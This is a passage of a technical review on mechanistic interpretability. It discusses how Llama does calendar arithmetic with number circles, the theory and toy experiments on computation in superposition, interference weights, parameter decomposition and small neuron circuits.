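One layer fits the heuristics account, since a few neurons make most of its contribution and a readable rule describes at least some of them, such as the two parity neurons. The last step, from 14 to February, might also be a look-up table, though nobody has looked for one. Llama is poor at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it doesn't seem to apply a general method for remainders. Its accuracy on months is 68% for totals of 13 to 24 but 31% for totals of 25 to 36, as one would expect if it had learned the table's rarer entries badly.

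But Llama uses the same neurons for months and hours, whereas a set of narrow rules learned separately for each subject would use different ones. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to "seven months after June", "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". Someone who labelled it from a list of such texts might call it polysemantic, although it has the same function in all of them.

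The features account can explain that job, because the neuron's inputs and outputs are positions on a number circle whatever the text is about. These circles are better candidates for multi-dimensional features than the ring of months, since the model computes with them. But they don't test superposition, because six circles take up at most 12 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's residual stream and their planes are almost exactly perpendicular.

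Models also reuse mechanisms other than addition. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that track how much of a target length remains. These heads are active both when the prompt asks for a ten-word sentence and when the model has to infer the length from earlier strings in the text. They compare position with target length, each represented on a matching curve, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for line breaks.

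### How far the result reaches

Todd and colleagues improved Llama's calendar arithmetic by training it only to bring its number circles for the month and the offset at layer 18 closer to their ideal shape, as they had done with the line-break helix. The training used totals up to 24. On month questions with totals up to 96, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers.

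Again, the cleaner shape did not account for the gain. Copying only the improved circles into the original model brought accuracy to just 37.3%, whereas copying the 16 directions with the largest differences between the two models recovered most of the improvement. Blurred number circles are therefore probably not the main reason Llama fails on large totals. The conversion from total to month is a more likely cause, because the patches into plain sums often recovered a correct total when Llama's answer was wrong.

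The mechanism may not generalise across models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find the directions that control the answers to plain sums and subtractions in Google's Gemma 4 12B. The 11 directions most like number circles had only 23% of the effect of the full subspace, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be partly because Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues did not test calendar questions, but if Gemma relies less on circles for ordinary sums, it may not use them for months either.

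Even in Llama, Feucht and colleagues studied only questions that count forwards. "Four months before July" would require subtraction, and "how many months from July to September?" would require finding the offset. The 28 neurons might help with both kinds of question, or Llama might use others. The team also did not explain how Llama converts August's place on the ring into an 8, or 14 into February.

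## Whether networks compute with superposed features or only store them

The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* stored more features than they had dimensions. From this result, Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that the networks people use in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In this picture, the larger network has room to represent every feature without interference, and the real network approximates it with some noise.

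To simulate a larger network, a network must compute new features from old ones, such as "in French and about a dog", and compute more of them than it has neurons. Storing many features isn't enough, because a network could hold a million features in 4,096 dimensions and copy them unchanged from layer to layer. It would then have the larger network's variables but carry out none of its steps. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features.

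Elhage and colleagues gave one example of a network computing with superposed features, which they trained to output the absolute value of each of many rarely active inputs. Separate circuits would need two ReLU neurons per input, but the network had fewer neurons than inputs and learned the task by sharing neurons among inputs. In one pattern they traced, a feature wrongly excited another feature's output, a different neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU removed the negative value. They warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

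### What reading and computing cost

A neuron has to read a superposed feature before it can compute with it, and it reads by taking a weighted sum of the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide an activation must be for one linear map to read back all $d$ features, whichever $k$ of them are active. In the worst case, the interference from all the active features points the same way. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$, each overlap then has to be below about $\varepsilon/k$, and random directions achieve this at a width of around

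$$\frac{k^2 \log d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that explains the activation, needs a width of only about $k \log(d/k)$, but a single layer doesn't run a search. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout hardly helps. The earlier ReLU readout of two features from one dimension doesn't contradict this, because it failed when both features were active.

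However, a network can tolerate rare failures. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for a typical set of active features, a linear readout needs a width of only about $k \log d$, because the interference mostly cancels. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the width at which simple threshold units can read the logical AND of every pair of features.

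The table applies these results to a million features with random directions. The first two rows allow an error of one half, and the second also allows a 1% chance of failure. The ranges in the last row cover different standards of accuracy and ways of setting the threshold.

| What the readout must recover | Width for 10 active features | Width for 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature, for every combination | about 22,000 | about 2.2 million |
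| Every feature, for a typical combination | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |
| The AND of every pair, for a typical combination | about 1,400–2,600 | about 21,000–29,000 |

So a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could support all the ANDs when ten features are active, but not when a hundred are. Real models need only some of the ANDs and can use better directions than random ones, so these figures don't limit them directly. Li and colleagues also give every AND its own unit, which saves dimensions but not neurons.

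Sharing neurons has a limit of its own, which Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove by counting. Suppose one architecture has to be able to compute any list of $F$ ANDs, and only its parameters determine which list. The same ANDs can appear in $F!$ different orders, so the parameters need at least $\log_2(F!)$ bits, or roughly $F \log F$. A network with a few layers of $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, it can therefore compute at most about

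$$\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

new features. For 4,096 neurons that is one or two million, leaving out constants. The number of features a layer can store, by contrast, grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit and make no errors, provided that only a few inputs are active at once.

This limit applies to an architecture that must handle any list, and a single task with a regular pattern can require far fewer resources. But much of what a language model learns, such as which athlete plays which sport, has no regular pattern, so the limit for arbitrary lists is probably more relevant.

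### Twenty-one ANDs from seven neurons

Computing the AND of every pair of features is a task with a regular pattern. A single neuron can compute one AND, like the earlier one for a dog's ears and snout, but giving each pair of 1,000 features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to use far fewer. They connect each neuron to a random set of features with weight 1 and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its set are active. They then read the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

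A small version with hand-picked sets shows how this works. Take seven features, A to G, and seven neurons connected to the sets ABCF, ABEG, ACDE, ADFG, BCDG, BDEF and CEFG. Every pair of features appears together in exactly two sets. To find out whether A and B are both active, average the neurons for ABCF and ABEG:

| Active features | ABCF | ABEG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
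| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E and G | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, C and E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If no more than two features are active, the average is 1 when the pair is present and at most 0.5 otherwise. A threshold between these values gives the right answer for all 21 pairs, so seven neurons compute 21 functions, with each neuron contributing to six. The inputs in the last row are less sparse. A, C and E together activate both neurons, and the readout wrongly indicates that A and B are present.

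Hänni and colleagues prove that random sets work for any fixed number of active features if there are enough neurons, and that the inputs can also be in superposition. They also describe layers that clean up errors between steps, so that a deep network can compute this way repeatedly. However, the guarantees hold only for very large networks. With inputs that are not in superposition, the required number of neurons grows as the eighth power of $\log d$, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. That is fewer than the 500 billion pairs, but it is not a useful estimate for a real model.

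Another of their results makes computation in superposition harder to detect. If a network is wide enough, a suitable linear map can read the AND of every pair of features from it, even when its weights are random. So a probe that finds "French and about a dog" in a language model's neurons doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

### The dispute over compressed computation

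These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have found such weights by training a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, which were rarely active and ranged from −1 to 1. The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

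Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network first placed its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlapped slightly, and a residual connection leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others. As a result, the MLP layer was in effect learning

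$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ comes from the overlaps. When the team set $M$ to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with $M$ lost its advantage as soon as the team continued training it without $M$. Increasing $M$ increased the advantage, up to a point. The network was therefore beating the baseline by fitting the linear term, not by computing 100 ReLUs.

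The reanalysis also has gaps. Shi and colleagues point out that its curves come from single runs. Bhagat and colleagues built a model by hand from $M$, but it did not match the trained network's loss, and they did not fully work out what the trained network does.

A change to the loss function produced a better example. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one of two functions perfectly and ignore the other, giving errors of 0 and 1, or share its neurons between them, giving errors of 0.8 on both. Ignoring one function gives the lower total squared error (1 against 1.28), but sharing gives the lower total when the errors are raised to the fourth power (0.82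 against 1).

With the fourth power, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. To test whether the sets identify the inputs, the researchers applied the firing strengths from one input to another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the network's largest output was the one for the second input. The sets resemble those Hänni and colleagues proposed, but the network's outputs are systematically too small, which limits the damage from interference.

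Results from other small networks are mixed. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability* trained networks on ANDs and found signs of a method that Adler and Shavit had proposed, in which groups of shared neurons act as a channel for each output. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a network trained on the AND of every pair of inputs learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse circuits that the theory describes. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on details such as the loss. Language models are trained with neither the square nor the fourth power of the error, so these experiments can't settle whether such models compute in superposition.

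### Connections that serve no purpose

If two layers both store features in superposition, the connections between those features get mixed together too. Suppose a layer only has to copy the three features in the toy models' triangle. Ideally, each feature would have no connection to the other two, but their overlap gives those connections a weight of −1/2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They do nothing useful, but they are real connections and might help explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a network.

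The note offers some evidence that language models have interference weights. In the one-layer model from "Towards Monosemanticity", the weights from SAE latents to output tokens are distributed similarly to those in a toy network known to use superposition. When the researchers trained the toy network twice from different random starts, the useful weights agreed between runs but the interference weights did not. Corresponding latents in two language models had shown a similar pattern.

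One can't remove the interference by deleting all the small weights. For a latent that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, the useful and useless weights overlap in size. A better test is to delete each weight in turn and see whether the loss rises, but there are a trillion connections between two layers of a million features each. Olah and colleagues tried substitutes that take less computation, such as measuring how often a weight has an effect, and some looked promising in toy networks. Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem by including only the features active on one prompt, so they don't describe the whole model.

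Olah and colleagues present this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. A poor dictionary would also produce meaningless connections, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the language model's own weights are in superposition. If they are, the heuristics account also has a problem, because a list of rules read from the weights would include many that exist only by accident.

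### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Parameter decomposition* looks for units of computation in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters:

1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$. Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent computation in superposition.
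2. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token.
3. Training removes the other pieces, fully or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage. It penalises any change in the model's output.
4. Further penalties keep the number of needed pieces small.

Step 3 is meant to prevent the splitting that affects SAEs. If the method split one mechanism into 50 narrow pieces and marked only one as needed on each text, some combinations would leave many of the other 49 switched on, making the output far too large. When the team allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas the number of transcoder units grew with the size of the dictionary.

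The method found about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Many of the pieces had a readable role. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and it is spread across several attention heads, so studying the heads one at a time would show only part of it. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) had used an earlier version of the method to find pieces for "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small.

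The pieces don't yet reproduce the model well. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the needed pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces found some that did moderate damage, and a longer search found some that changed the output drastically. The method also doesn't explain how pieces interact inside the neurons, where an AND would take place.

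The number of pieces is no evidence for superposition either. The six matrices in a layer could each be split into 768 pieces that don't overlap, for a total of 4,608, and the fullest layer used only 3,709. An individual matrix might still have more than 768, and the method may have missed rare pieces or merged several into one. Some pieces appeared to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the reading was positive or negative. Olah and colleagues had described how this could happen. If a network stores two features as opposites in one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both.

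### Small circuits in a large model

Arora and colleagues found their 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement without a dictionary or any new components. They used the neurons' firing strengths and a better way of scoring each neuron's influence. The older method estimates influence by averaging over several steps between two inputs, and its results are noisy. The newer method freezes the attention patterns and other non-linear parts of the model at their current values, so it can trace influence backwards in a single pass. The newer method closed the remaining gap in size between circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE latents.

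The test sentences came from four simple templates, and a circuit for "The parents are" may not cover agreement in ordinary text. The result is also weak evidence on whether circuits share neurons, because a neuron in this circuit could belong to many others. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, enough for roughly 2,300 separate circuits of 200 neurons each. The model can surely do more than 2,300 things, so unless most of its circuits are much smaller, they must overlap.

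But circuits can overlap without superposition. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for both calendar questions and plain sums do the same job in each case. In superposition, one neuron would contribute to different jobs, and the pattern of other active neurons would distinguish them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what a neuron computes in each task, not just how many tasks use it.

### Rules that share neurons

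The seven-neuron network follows 21 rules of the form "if A and B are active, report the pair AB". These are the kind of narrow rules that the heuristics account describes, but no neuron carries out any of them alone. Together they make up a larger, sparser network, which the smaller one runs in superposition. A researcher could therefore correctly call the seven-neuron network a bag of heuristics after listing its rules, or a case of superposition after studying its neurons.

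If language models compute with superposed features, the superposition and heuristics accounts describe the same system at two levels. The description in terms of rules could be long, as the heuristics account implies, even though no single neuron or weight corresponds to a rule. This would explain why removing a few neurons often weakens a rule without destroying it, and does some harm to other behaviour.

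A network should use the same neuron for several patterns only if it has too few neurons to give each pattern its own. OthelloGPT seems to fit this, since each layer has about twice as many neurons as there are patterns to detect, and many neurons specialise in a single move. A language model has far more to learn relative to its size, so it is more likely to need to share neurons between patterns.

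The evidence that language models do share neurons in this way is indirect. They have many polysemantic neurons, but features that are rotated without overlapping could also produce these. The one-layer model has connections that look like interference, though they could result from a poor dictionary. Removing the neurons behind one arithmetic rule makes the model somewhat worse at problems the rule doesn't cover, but those neurons may have been labelled inaccurately.

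Researchers would have direct evidence that a language model computes with superposed features if they identified more distinct functions than neurons in one of its layers and showed that later layers use those functions. Showing that they are used is essential because even random networks contain readable ANDs. The account also predicts particular mistakes. The rule for A and B fails when A, C and E are active, which can be predicted from just a list of which neurons serve which rules. Beckmann and colleagues traced many of the taxi model's wrong turns to overlapping directions, but those errors came from reading a stored location, not from computing with shared neurons. Nobody appears to have predicted a language model's mistake from the rules that share its neurons.
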